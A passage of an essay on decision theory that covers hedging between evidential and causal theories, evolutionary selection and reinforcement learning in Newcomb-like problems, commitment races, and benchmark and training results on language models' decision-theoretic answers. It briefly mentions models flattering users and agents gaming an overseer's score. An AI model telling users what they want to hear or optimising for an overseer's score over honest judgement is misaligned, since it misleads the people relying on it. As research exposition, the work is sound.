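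Their main example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a cure. The transparent box holds one dose, and the opaque box holds ten if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing has an expected value of 9.9 lives under EDT and two-boxing 1.1, a difference of 8.8. Under CDT, two-boxing is better by one life.

Now suppose that other agents face the same problem. Some of them, c in number, always choose as she does, and a of them always do the opposite. EDT's advantage for one-boxing becomes:

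8.8 × (1 + c − a) lives

With three agents like her and no opposites, it is 35.2 lives. With one agent like her and three opposites, it is −8.8 lives, so under EDT she should take both boxes.

MacAskill and colleagues think she should expect many more agents like her than opposites, unless she has reason to think she is special, and that an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. Their expectation seems reasonable for agents who reason as she does, since similar reasoning produces the correlation. But she must also judge how similar an agent must be to count as like her. Nearby people give her some evidence about this, but most of the agents would live in the far future or in distant parts of the universe, where she will never observe them. Two EDT agents could share all the evidence they will ever have and still disagree about c and a.

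### Acting while unsure which theory is correct

An agent who has doubts about her theory might hedge. MacAskill develops a suggestion of Nozick's that she should weight each theory's valuation of an act by her credence in that theory (her confidence that it is correct):

MEV(A) = Σ C(D) × V_D(A)

C(D) is her credence in theory D, V_D(A) is the value that D gives to act A, and MEV stands for "meta expected value".

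MacAskill thinks people already choose in roughly this way. In one case, the transparent box holds a stick of gum and the opaque box may hold the means to save a million lives. He finds it obvious that one should take only the opaque box. In a second case, the transparent box can save a million lives, and the opaque box may hold the means to save another million, plus the gum. He finds it just as obvious that one should take both. CDT recommends two-boxing in both cases and EDT recommends one-boxing in both, so neither theory fits both judgements. An agent with some credence in each theory would agree with both judgements, because in each case a million lives are at stake according to one theory and only a stick of gum according to the other.

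MacAskill used to call himself a "stark-raving one-boxer", but he has almost no inclination to take one box when the stakes are more even, with $10 in the transparent box and perhaps $20 in the opaque one. He feels inclined to one-box again only when the opaque prize is about twenty times the transparent one. MacAskill and colleagues also report running a study in which people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake under EDT. The ratio in the standard problem is a thousand to one, so some one-boxers in surveys may believe mostly in CDT.

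Hedging also gives an agent a reason to reflect. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that someone facing the boxes of medicine can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that explains the decision theory humanity settled on after long reflection. She will forget the book once she has chosen. Both CDT and EDT imply that she should save the $5, then take both boxes under CDT or one under EDT. Yet with so many lives at stake, not buying the book seems reckless. Unless she values knowledge for itself, the results of idealised reflection are worth something to her only if she has some doubt about her theory.

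### The evidentialist's wager

If hedging is right, an altruist who mostly believes in CDT may still have to act as EDT recommends. Suppose she can make a sacrifice that costs 1 unit of value. N other agents face similar choices, and EDT counts 0.1 units for each of them, because her sacrifice is evidence that they will make theirs. CDT counts nothing for them. If her credence in EDT is 10%, the sacrifice is worth:

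0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (0.1N − 1) = 0.01N − 1

This is positive once N exceeds 100. With a credence of p in EDT, the threshold is 10/p:

| Credence in EDT | Sacrifice favoured when N exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0 | Never |

MacAskill and colleagues make the same calculation for the boxes of medicine. An agent with only 1% credence in EDT should take one box if doing so raises by one percentage point the probability that each of about 1,025 others will do the same. They think this number is conservative, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10¹⁶ future lives. The argument also works for FDT, because FDT too can take account of correlations without causal influence.

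If N were a million, every agent in the table except the last would make the sacrifice. Their beliefs would still differ, and their behaviour in this case would not show which theory each of them favoured. The last agent gives EDT a probability of zero, so no number of correlated agents can make EDT matter to it, just as no number of heads can persuade the observer who gave the biased coin a probability of zero.

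The agreement depends on several things besides credence. A selfish agent has no reason to count benefits to strangers, and an agent who expects more opposites than matches will hedge towards the other act. In an infinite universe, the wager also needs a way to compare infinite totals. MacAskill and colleagues use a rule that compares the expected value of two acts within larger and larger regions around the agent, and favours an act if its expected value stays higher from some size onwards. Under EDT, the stakes then grow without limit as the regions grow, so any credence in EDT above zero is enough. But the ranking can reverse if the same people are in different places, even if they are equally well off. This conflicts with the principle that a world is at least as good as another if everyone in it is at least as well off. MacAskill and colleagues accept that this is a serious drawback,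 but reply that avoiding it would make many infinite worlds impossible to compare.

### Whether the theories share a scale

The wager adds EDT's valuation of an act to CDT's, which makes sense only if both use the same units. In ethics, such comparisons are difficult. It is hard to say, for example, whether breaking a promise is worse under one moral theory than letting someone die is under another. MacAskill and colleagues argue that decision theories are easier to compare because they differ in the probabilities they use, not in the value they assign to outcomes. If saving a life is worth 1 unit on an agent's moral views, it is worth 1 unit under either theory.

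They extend the argument to agents whose values have to be inferred from their preferences. A theorem by the philosopher James Joyce derives an agent's values from what she prefers on the supposition that something is true. Evidential and causal supposition differ when she supposes that she will perform an act, but coincide when she supposes something trivially true, such as "it will rain or it won't". Her preferences on that supposition therefore yield the same values under CDT and EDT.

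A critic could still say that this scale rigs the result. Someone unsure whether to maximise average or total welfare might decide that the two views have equal stakes in a world with one person. In a world of n people, raising everyone's welfare by one unit would then matter n times as much on the total view, so the total view would nearly always win. MacAskill and colleagues answer with a case where their scale gives EDT the lower stakes. An agent can take $10,000 for charity along with an opaque box that may hold $20,000, or take only the opaque box. Her evil twin faces the same choice with half the money and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. CDT favours taking both boxes by $10,000. EDT would favour taking one box by $9,600 without the twin, but because his choice matches hers, it does so by only $4,800.

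Their example proves that the scale doesn't favour EDT in every case, but they expect such cases to be rare. Someone who found the usual result suspicious could choose a scale on which the gap between the best and worst acts is the same size under every theory. An agent with 10% credence in EDT would then refuse to make the sacrifice however large N was. But it is hard to see why someone who cares about lives would adopt that scale, since it would treat a million lives at stake under one theory the same as a stick of gum at stake under another.

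A deeper doubt is whether the theories' expected values measure the same thing, even when the theories agree on the values of outcomes. Suppose an agent who has lost Omega's coin toss has 10% credence in UDT. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 under UDT, and paying now is worth −$100 under the other theories. If she hedges by weighting these values by her credences, she gets 0.1 × $4,950 − 0.9 × $100 = $405, so she pays. Both values are in dollars, but the first is an average over a coin toss that she knows she has lost, and she may doubt that it measures what paying is worth to her now. A defender of hedging can answer that it does if UDT is correct, and she gives that a 10% chance.

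### A rule for choosing between rules

An agent might also doubt that she should weight theories by credence. Under a rival rule, My Favourite Theory, she follows whichever theory she thinks is most likely to be correct, so someone 90% confident in CDT would never make the sacrifice. If she is unsure which rule to use, she needs another rule for choosing between them, and she may be unsure about that one too. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution.

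MacAskill replies that if it is arbitrary to consider doubts about theories but ignore doubts about rules, it is equally arbitrary to consider doubts about facts but ignore doubts about theories, so we would have to reject decision theory too. He also expects the rules to agree in most cases. For example, one rule weights theories by the agent's unconditional credences, and another by her credences conditional on her act. The two can differ only if her act is evidence about which theory is correct, as it is for Sophie. With the numbers MacAskill gives her, the first rule recommends taking one box and the second recommends taking both.

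The regress can also settle down by itself. Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. One rule values it at its average, and a cautious rule values it midway between the average and the worst case. An agent who gives each rule 50% credence has two possible values for the act. She can apply the same two rules to those values, then to the results, and so on:

| Level | Averaging rule | Cautious rule |
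|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.328 |
| Limit | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The values are certain to meet at a fixed point if four conditions hold:

- The agent considers a finite number of rules, with the same credences at every level.
- Every rule gives every act a value, on a single numerical scale.
- Small changes in the values a rule receives make only small changes in the value it returns.
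- When the possible values of an act differ, its final value lies strictly between the highest and the lowest.

She then knows how much the act is worth without being certain of any rule. But the last condition excludes some rules that people take seriously. My Favourite Theory violates it whenever there are two theories, because it always returns one of the extremes. A rule that values an act by its worst case also violates it, and can determine an agent's choices even when she gives it little credence. Suppose she gives that rule 1% credence at every level and the averaging rule 99%. An act with a 99% chance of being worth 1, and otherwise worth nothing, loses 1% of its value at each step and ends up at zero, so she would prefer a guaranteed 0.0001. If she also gives some credence to a rule that values an act by its best case, the values never converge.

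MacAskill gives an example in which the recommendation flips between two options forever. It uses a rule based on the square roots of values and rescales the numbers at each level. The second condition excludes this example because the rule's answers depend on an arbitrary choice of units. MacAskill himself responds that in such cases there may be no fact about which option is most rational.

Even when the regress ends for each agent, it can end at different values for different agents. If the agent in the table had given the averaging rule 90% credence instead of 50%, her values would have converged to about 0.455. She would then refuse a guaranteed 0.4 in place of the act, while the original agent would accept it. The proof also assumes that an agent's choice doesn't affect the probabilities of different states, so it doesn't cover the dispute between CDT and EDT. To apply it to that dispute,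 an agent would have to start from the values the two theories give to each act, which again requires a common scale.

### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers change their minds about decision theory more often through reflective equilibrium than by calculating fixed points. In reflective equilibrium, someone compares her verdicts about particular cases with general principles and revises whichever she is less sure of until they fit. Spencer and Wells did something like this when they gave up an unrestricted dominance principle because they were surer that the agent with the two buttons should use her left hand.

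Two people can use this method without error and reach very different conclusions. If one is most confident that an agent should take both of Newcomb's boxes, and the other that an agent should cooperate with her twin, each can build a consistent set of principles around their own verdict. Starting values can influence moral reflection in a similar way.

One objection to the method is that it reasons backwards. The verdict that an agent should choose an act is only a claim that the reasons for it are decisive, so it can't be one of those reasons. Suppose a man feels strongly that he should play a new casino game but can't work out the odds. He assigns a high probability to winning because that would make it sensible to play. According to the objection, people who adopt a decision theory because it tells them to cooperate with a twin are making the same mistake.

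On this view, a verdict is only a clue, and a person should look for the reason behind it and judge that reason on its own merits. She may find that she favors smoking in the smoking lesion problem because she thinks choosing isn't about managing the news. She may also find that she accepts the verdict about the twin because the twin is logically guaranteed to do as she does, which sounds a lot like managing the news. FDT lets her keep both verdicts if she thinks of herself as an algorithm that runs in two places. But she should accept that picture only if she has some reason to believe it besides the fact that it preserves both verdicts.

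A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that a strong verdict may reflect good reasons that nobody has yet put into words. That reply would be more convincing if anyone had checked how often such verdicts turn out to be right. MacAskill's experience with the $10 and $20 boxes also weakens the reply, because his verdict changed with the size of the prizes while both theories' recommendations stayed the same. He takes this as a sign that people hedge sensibly, but even if he is right, the verdict was a poor guide to which theory is correct.

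Still, principles that look convincing by themselves can be wrong, and people often discover this by considering cases. Critics of the method can accept this, because a good case gives a reason as well as a verdict. In the button case, the reason is that left-handers end up richer on average.

Setting verdicts aside would remove one source of disagreement among reflective agents, but they would still have to judge the reasons for each theory. A causal theorist may find it compelling to object that evidential decision theory recommends managing the news, while an evidential theorist does not, and neither has a deeper reason to offer the other. The objection to verdicts may also weaken money-pump arguments, because a sure loss over several choices doesn't show what is wrong with any one of them. An agent who keeps losing money to the seller of boxes would know that her choices fit together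 badly, but not which of her reasons to give up.

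## Selection among competing agents

Two agents may reflect without error and still rank their basic principles differently, but competition could make the surviving agents alike. If agents who earn more leave more copies of themselves, whether as offspring, imitators or installed software, a decision procedure can become dominant in a population even if no one is persuaded that it is correct. Which procedure becomes dominant depends mostly on whom the agents meet and on what others can find out about them.

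### When cooperators meet cooperators

Suppose members of a large population meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once. A cooperator loses c units of payoff and gives the other player b units, where b is larger than c. A defector loses nothing and gives nothing. Each player inherits one of the two acts, and players with higher average payoffs leave more copies.

With probability r, a player is paired with someone of her own type. Otherwise she is paired with a random member of the population, in which a share x cooperates. Biologists and economists call this assortative matching. It is common among relatives, for example. If a rare trait passes from one parent to each child with probability 1/2, a child who has it shares it with a sibling about half the time, so r is 1/2.

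The chance of meeting a cooperator is r + (1 − r)x for a cooperator and (1 − r)x for a defector. Their average payoffs are therefore:

Cooperator: b × [r + (1 − r)x] − c

Defector: b × (1 − r)x

Subtracting the second from the first leaves rb − c. The share x cancels out, so cooperation spreads whenever rb is greater than c, even if cooperators start out rare. With b = 3 and c = 1, it spreads when r is above 1/3. If 10% of the population cooperates and r is 0.5, cooperators average 0.65 and defectors 0.15. If r is 0.2, cooperators average −0.16 and defectors 0.24. When matching is random (r = 0), defectors always earn c more and take over.

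An EDT agent who belongs to this population but doesn't know her own type reasons with the same inequality. Her act is evidence about her type, and so about her partner. She cooperates if

b × [P(partner cooperates | I cooperate) − P(partner cooperates | I defect)] > c

and the difference in the brackets is r. A CDT agent uses one probability for both acts, finds that cooperating costs her c, and defects whatever r is. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argued that Jeffrey's evidential version of decision theory is the correct framework for evolutionary game theory when encounters are correlated. When they are random, the conditional and unconditional probabilities are equal, and the choice of framework makes no difference.

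The parallel fails if the agent knows her type. If she is sure that she is a cooperator, her partner cooperates with probability r + (1 − r)x whatever she does. As in the tickle defence, her act then gives no further evidence about her partner's choice, so EDT recommends defecting. Cooperators would still spread, but they would not include EDT agents who know their own type this well.

### Values that have the same effect

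Competition can also produce cooperation by changing what agents want. In *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull 2012), each individual inherits a utility function, which may be almost anything. Individuals meet in pairs, with some degree of assortative matching. Nobody can see a partner's utility function, so each individual uses her own to choose the best reply to the mixture of types she might meet. Her payoffs, not her utility, determine how many copies she leaves.

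Alger and Weibull ask which type could resist a small group of newcomers of any other type. They find that it has the utility function

u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. The first term is her own payoff. The second is what she would get if everyone did as she does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's rule of acting only on maxims one could will as universal law. The weight κ is her "degree of morality", and the stable degree equals the index of assortativity, which plays the part of r above. If individuals meet at random, purely selfish ones can therefore persist. If like tends to meet like, selfish individuals lose out wherever selfishness leads them to behave differently.

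In the game with benefit b and cost c, such an individual gains κb − c in utility by cooperating. If κ = r, she cooperates exactly when rb > c, just as the EDT agent does. But she takes her partner's behaviour as given, as CDT recommends, and cooperates because she cares about doing what would be best if everyone did it. An observer could not tell from their play which of the two had an unusual decision theory and which had unusual values.

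In the model, selection also favours some behaviour that neither CDT nor EDT would recommend. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 7 while the cooperator gets 2. Individuals with the stable degree of morality never cooperate if the index is 1/4 or less, and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. At 1/2 they cooperate two-thirds of the time, and they strictly prefer this mixture to either act. An expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a random mixture to every act in it, because the mixture's value is an average of theirs. So selection in this case favours individuals who violate a rule that nearly all decision theorists accept.

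Researchers still disagree about how general the result is. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, give a counterexample to the main theorem as published in 2013 and a way to repair it. They also show that the result fails if individuals can settle on mixed strategies or on different roles. According to the paper, when mixed strategies are allowed, any stable type behaves like an ordinary altruist, who puts some weight on her partner's payoff and so has a third motive for the same generous behaviour.

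### Newcomb's problem with visible types

Partners in these models cannot see what kind of agent they have met. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, consider what happens if they can. Their model draws players at random from two populations, predictors and people whose choices they predict. Some of the people in the second population are "backtrackers", who take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, and take one box. The others ignore it and take both. Predictors observe each player's type and can therefore foresee the choice, so backtrackers do better and spread. Albert and Heiner add a causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation, which makes sense because a player's type exists before the prediction and can influence it.

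The result depends heavily on how well predictors can identify an agent's type. If they are right with probability p and the boxes hold the usual sums, each type's average winnings equal the expected value that EDT assigns to its choice. One-boxers therefore spread when p is above 50.05%. If predictors are only guessing, both types find the million equally often, but two-boxers earn $1,000 more, so one-boxers die out.

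Competition does not favour EDT in general. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, agents who would leave the $1,000 behind earn far more on average than EDT agents, and so do hitchhikers who pay the driver. A type's reproductive success depends on how much its members earn across all the situations they face. UDT ranks policies in much the same way, but it weights situations by the agent's prior probabilities rather than by how often they actually occur.

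In counterfactual mugging, which policy spreads can depend on whether agents face separate coin tosses or a shared one. If Omega tosses a separate coin for each agent, payers gain $4,950 on average and refusers get nothing, so payers spread. If one toss decides for the whole population and lands tails, every payer loses $100 and nobody receives the $10,000. Refusers then leave more copies, even though their policy had the lower expected payoff before the toss.

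Average earnings can also be misleading at first. In the smoking lesion problem, smokers average $109,000 and abstainers $892,000. If people inherited both the lesion and their smoking habits, smokers would initially leave fewer copies, even though smoking is harmless. But the lesion kills most of its carriers, so it would become rare. Among people without it, smokers are $1,000 better off, so smoking could then spread. An observer who saw only the first few generations would wrongly conclude that competition had shown abstaining to be the better choice.

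### Learning as a form of selection

A similar process can take place inside one agent. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually does more of what has earned high rewards. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study what such programs learn when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. In their example, a self-driving car that drives cautiously on a few random days may have fewer accidents, but if other drivers learn that cars of its type are always cautious, those drivers may start cutting in front of them.

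In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows how often the agent takes one box but can't foresee any particular choice. Taking two boxes adds 5 to the reward, and a full opaque box adds 10. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p. The average rewards are:

One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

Policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

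| How often it takes one box | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 (if it ever tried) | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 (if it ever tried) | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But a learner that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each act will find that, at every level of p, taking both boxes yields 5 more. It therefore takes both more often, the predictor fills the box less often, and the learner's overall reward falls from near 10 to 5.

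Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a learner of this kind keeps trying every act, estimates the rewards accurately and increasingly picks the act with the highest estimate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one where every act the policy uses is the best available while the learner follows that policy. Simple programs can therefore satisfy Jeffrey's condition without reasoning about it. If a learner stops experimenting early, the theorem no longer rules out one-boxing, because the learner may never discover that taking both boxes pays more.

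A single learning method also doesn't always lead to a single policy. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that follows the same policy, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. "Always a" and "always b" are both ratifiable, so an agent that starts out mostly choosing b can get stuck with half the possible reward. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks the act with the higher estimated reward can't follow this policy, so it never settles. Other learners settle on the right mixture in a similar problem if they reduce their experimenting slowly enough, but Bell and colleagues construct a case in which even these learners' policies never stop changing.

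The results are very different if the predictor foresees each choice with fixed accuracy. A learner that tries one box then usually finds the money, so it learns to one-box. A 2016 abstract, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that ordinary learners in a Newcomb problem and a prisoner's dilemma came to choose whichever act had the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues consider their own kind of predictor more realistic for AI systems. A program can randomise its choices, and someone who reads its source code may learn the odds without knowing how any one choice will turn out.

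The learner's choice also depends on what it evaluates. In several earlier models, the learner estimates the value of whole policies and generally comes to prefer the one with the highest evidential expected value. Such a learner would compare the figures in the table's last column and take one box. If agents with fixed policies competed for rewards in that environment, one-boxers would also drive out the agents that learned to take both boxes. Competition between agents and learning within an agent can therefore favour opposite choices in the same problem.

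Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with methods that adjust a policy directly instead of estimating the value of each act. Developers often train language models this way, and the next section discusses an experiment that trained one such model, Kimi K2.6.

### Commitment races

Capable agents can also compete by binding themselves. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and each may demand $9 or yield. If only one demands, it gets $9 and the other gets $1. If both yield, they get $5 each, and if both demand, they get nothing.

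Sharing a decision theory doesn't determine who gets the $9. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine CDT agents that can consult an oracle about what any program will probably do, including programs that consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is a best reply to the others', and that for every equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. Here, one equilibrium gives the $9 to the first agent and another gives it to the second, so perfect reasoning from the same theory could lead to either.

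An agent can gain by committing first to demanding $9, because a rival that knows it will certainly make that demand does best to yield. The person who wrote 9 in Slepnev's number game gained in this way from an opponent that could predict her. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting and safety, calls the competition to commit first a commitment race. Each agent has a reason to commit before it learns, or even works out, what the other has done. Agents may therefore commit before they have thought much about the commitment, and if both commit to demanding $9, both get nothing.

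Selection would not necessarily remove either kind of agent. Suppose some members of a population always demand $9, the rest always yield, and they meet at random. When demanders are rare, they mostly meet yielders and do well. As they become more common, they meet one another more often and earn less. When 80% are demanders, both types average $1.80. The population stays near that mixture, although everyone would get $5 if nobody made demands.

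Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of FDT's proposers, has replied that only foolish agents would reward an early commitment. If he considers $5 a fair share, he would agree to a demand for $6 with slightly less than 5/6 probability, and to a demand for $9 with slightly less than 5/9 probability. The demander expects just under $5 in either case, so it gains nothing by demanding more than $5, however early it committed. If every capable agent responded like this, and all agreed about what was fair, they would have no reason to race to commit first.

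It is uncertain whether they would all respond like this. Even someone sympathetic to realism about rationality can doubt that all superintelligent agents would converge on one decision procedure, since well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in the standard thought experiments. Defenders of coordination can answer that such agents would gain a great deal by agreeing, and might expect one another to see this. But an incentive to agree on some procedure doesn't determine which one. Two agents who each think their own fair share is $6 both have a reason to avoid conflict, yet they may still fail to reach a deal.

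Yudkowsky's policy also depends on meeting other agents that follow it. In a population where everyone follows it, demanders earn slightly less than $5 and cannot spread. But a single agent that adopted it in the mixed population above would average about $1.44, compared with $1.80 for the others, because it often turns down its $1. A few such agents would do better than the rest if they sought one another out and met in more than a tenth of their encounters. So the same types and payoffs can lead to a peaceful or a quarrelsome population, depending on which agents were there first and whom they met.

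The first agent to commit might gain enough power to decide how all later agents choose. Those agents would then share one decision procedure, but a rival that committed earlier might have imposed a different one.

### Successful behaviour and correct theories

Competition selects on what agents do, so it cannot separate theories that lead to the same behaviour. Alger and Weibull note that if enough types are possible, no type can do strictly better than every newcomer, because some newcomers behave exactly as the residents do and earn the same. When a person's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, every degree of morality leads to the same choice and does equally well. Decision theories also agree on most everyday choices, so competition would put little pressure on agents that rarely met predictors or agents like themselves.

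How others reward an agent can also hide its decision theory. Oesterheld (2019) considers agents that try to get a high score from an overseer. If the overseer bases the score on the expected value of the agent's act, the agent's behaviour may reflect the overseer's decision theory, the agent's, or both. Suppose the overseer accepts EDT and scores choices in Newcomb's problem without looking inside the opaque box. One-boxing then gets the higher score, and a CDT agent that wants a high score will take one box because its choice causes the score. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that the agent follows EDT.

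If conditions varied, selection would act more on the decision procedure itself. An agent that always cooperates does badly where r is low, and one that always defects does badly where r is high. An agent that can work out r and compare rb with c does well in both places, so a population that moved between them might come to consist of such agents. This is probably the best reason to expect competition to produce a general procedure and not just a collection of local habits. If agents often faced transparent-box and hitchhiker problems, the procedure would have to handle those too, so it would probably evaluate policies more as UDT does than as EDT does. It might still take two boxes when nobody could have read the agent's type, and agents would not need to agree about problems too rare to affect their earnings.

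A causal theorist could expect all this to happen and still think that the surviving agents choose irrationally. Each cooperator in the first model would have earned c more by defecting against the same partner, and she does well because her partners tend to cooperate. An evidential theorist could likewise think CDT agents irrational in a world with random matching and no predictors, even though they would survive there as easily as she would. Neither theorist could treat survival as proof of correctness without first accepting long-run earnings in a particular environment as the test of a rational choice, and the dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about whether to accept such a test.

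## Evidence from language models

Language models can explain their choices, unlike the inherited types that compete in models of selection. A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The best models can accurately state both sides of the argument over Newcomb's problem. Researchers can ask a model the same question a thousand times with no memory of earlier answers, or change its training and ask again, which they can't do with philosophers. If better reasoning leads towards one decision theory, more capable models might already be moving towards it.

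### What DTBench measures

Most of the evidence comes from DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb's problem and cases like it. Caspar Oesterheld, who helped devise the adversarial offer, wrote most of them. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions test understanding and have correct answers. A typical one describes a case and asks what CDT recommends. Random guessing would score 40%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that a second expert checked every question and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answers 98% of them correctly.

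The other 130 questions ask for the model's own view, for instance whether it would take one box. These have no agreed answers, so the benchmark records whether each reply matches EDT, CDT, both or neither.

FDT and UDT usually recommend the "EDT" answer too, so a high EDT score mainly indicates that a model rejects CDT. Only a few questions distinguish EDT, FDT and UDT from one another, using cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker, evidential blackmail and counterfactual mugging. The smoking lesion problem hardly appears, because defenders of EDT deny that their theory recommends not smoking.

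Answers to some of the questions also depend on attitudes to things other than decision theory. In one, an AI assistant checking a programmer's code notices that the finished program will behave more like a CDT agent than an EDT agent. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, answered no in all four runs. That counts as a CDT answer, but a model might answer no just because the programmer seems unlikely to care.

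### More capable models reject CDT more often

In 2024 the team behind DTBench found that models with a better grasp of decision theory gave more EDT answers. In August 2026 it reported these correlations between the share of EDT answers and three other quantities:

| | Score on DTBench's understanding questions | TextArena, a separate measure of ability | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 (flagship models) |
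| OpenAI's models | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Across all companies, the correlation with understanding was about 0.8, and leaving out Anthropic lowered it only to 0.78. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, was 94% for Anthropic and 30% for OpenAI.

Anthropic's figures are so high that they are hard to interpret. Among its models, release date predicts attitudes just as well as understanding does, so anything that Anthropic changed steadily from one release to the next would predict them too. For example, it might have trained each model on more text from LessWrong than the last. The looser pattern among other companies' models may be better evidence, because those companies are less likely to have all changed the same thing.

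The pattern could also arise if every model leaned slightly towards EDT and the weaker ones misunderstood the questions and so answered more erratically. To test this, the team grouped questions about the same scenario. Among models with the same measured understanding of a scenario, those with more general ability were still more likely to choose the EDT answer. This makes the explanation less likely, but a handful of questions measures understanding only roughly, so general ability may partly reflect comprehension that the questions missed.

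Anthropic found the same correlation in its own tests of Opus 4.7 and later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one underlying model with different safeguards, also compares each model's answers when it uses different amounts of computing power to think. Both understanding and agreement with EDT rose with more thinking. This is the closest result to an experiment on reflection, since a model's training stays fixed while the amount of thought varies. The DTBench team made a similar comparison among the newest models but found the results too noisy to draw much from.

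A model that thinks for longer may use the time to recall what it has read as well as to reason. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, Mythos 5 considered evidential blackmail and refused to pay, as both FDT and CDT recommend. It correctly compared the expected losses of the two policies, but it also recognised the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled their verdict and wrote that the expected answer was no.

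Mythos 5 may be moving towards FDT more than EDT. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose the answer they shared. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT, and it followed FDT in 10 of those. These figures rely on the model's own judgement of what FDT recommends, because no expert has labelled the questions for FDT.

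Results for Opus 4.7 are less clear-cut. On 17 questions, not counting those that also test other attitudes, the model didn't consistently give the EDT answer. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of these, so a preference for FDT can't explain the model's answers to those 13. One of them was a variant of the smoking lesion problem. If the tickle defence works, both theories recommend the equivalent of smoking in this case, but the model chose the equivalent of abstaining.

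### Changing the question

Language models have largely agreed on famous problems in informal tests. In early 2026, seven leading models from different companies all said they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. Six also said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, though Kimi K2.5 said so with little confidence. The seventh declined to give a personal answer. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking, as does EDT if the tickle defence applies to the smoking lesion problem but not to Newcomb's problem.

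The tester then reduced the prize in the opaque box from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a 99% accurate predictor, the expected values under both EDT and FDT are:

One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $991

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010

CDT recommends both boxes as usual, so the three theories now agree. DeepSeek's model did this calculation and switched to two boxes, and Kimi switched as well. Grok 4 got about the same figures but still took one box, which none of the three theories recommends. It may have learned that one-boxing is the right answer to Newcomb's problem without connecting that answer to the reasons for it.

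Answers also depend on whose opinion the prompt evokes. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes under the standard wording but took one box when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers and think about its own position. Yet *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that when experimenters asked Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a hundred times each to name the correct decision theory, both named FDT every time.

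Fable 5's two-boxing under the standard wording doesn't fit the decision theory it names. Perhaps the model was reporting academic opinion until the questioner asked for its own. But the instruction to ignore philosophers may have suggested that the questioner wanted an unorthodox answer. A reader of the Kimi experiment raised a similar worry about asking models whether they favour FDT. Few people other than FDT's supporters bring it up, so a model that tells users what they want to hear would often praise it.

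### Training Kimi to defect

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows that training that never mentions decision theory can change a model's views about it. ("RL" is reinforcement learning.) The experiment used Kimi K2.6, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 32 prompts that each described a single game against another copy of the model.

In one game, two stalls at a fair sell the same goods, and each must keep its price or cut it. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the scores depend on whether each poem mentions a river. In the basic version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In some prompts, a lone defector got 10 instead. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "defect", but Kimi still reliably recognised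 the prisoner's dilemma.

The experimenters sampled 16 answers at a time to each prompt. They scored each answer by the points it would earn, on average, against the other 15. The training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and answers that scored below it less likely. If 12 of the 16 cooperate, the scores are:

Cooperator: (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.47

Defector: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60

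Group average: (12 × 0.47 + 4 × 1.60) / 16 = 0.75

So the training makes defection more likely, and the same happens at every other mixture:

| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
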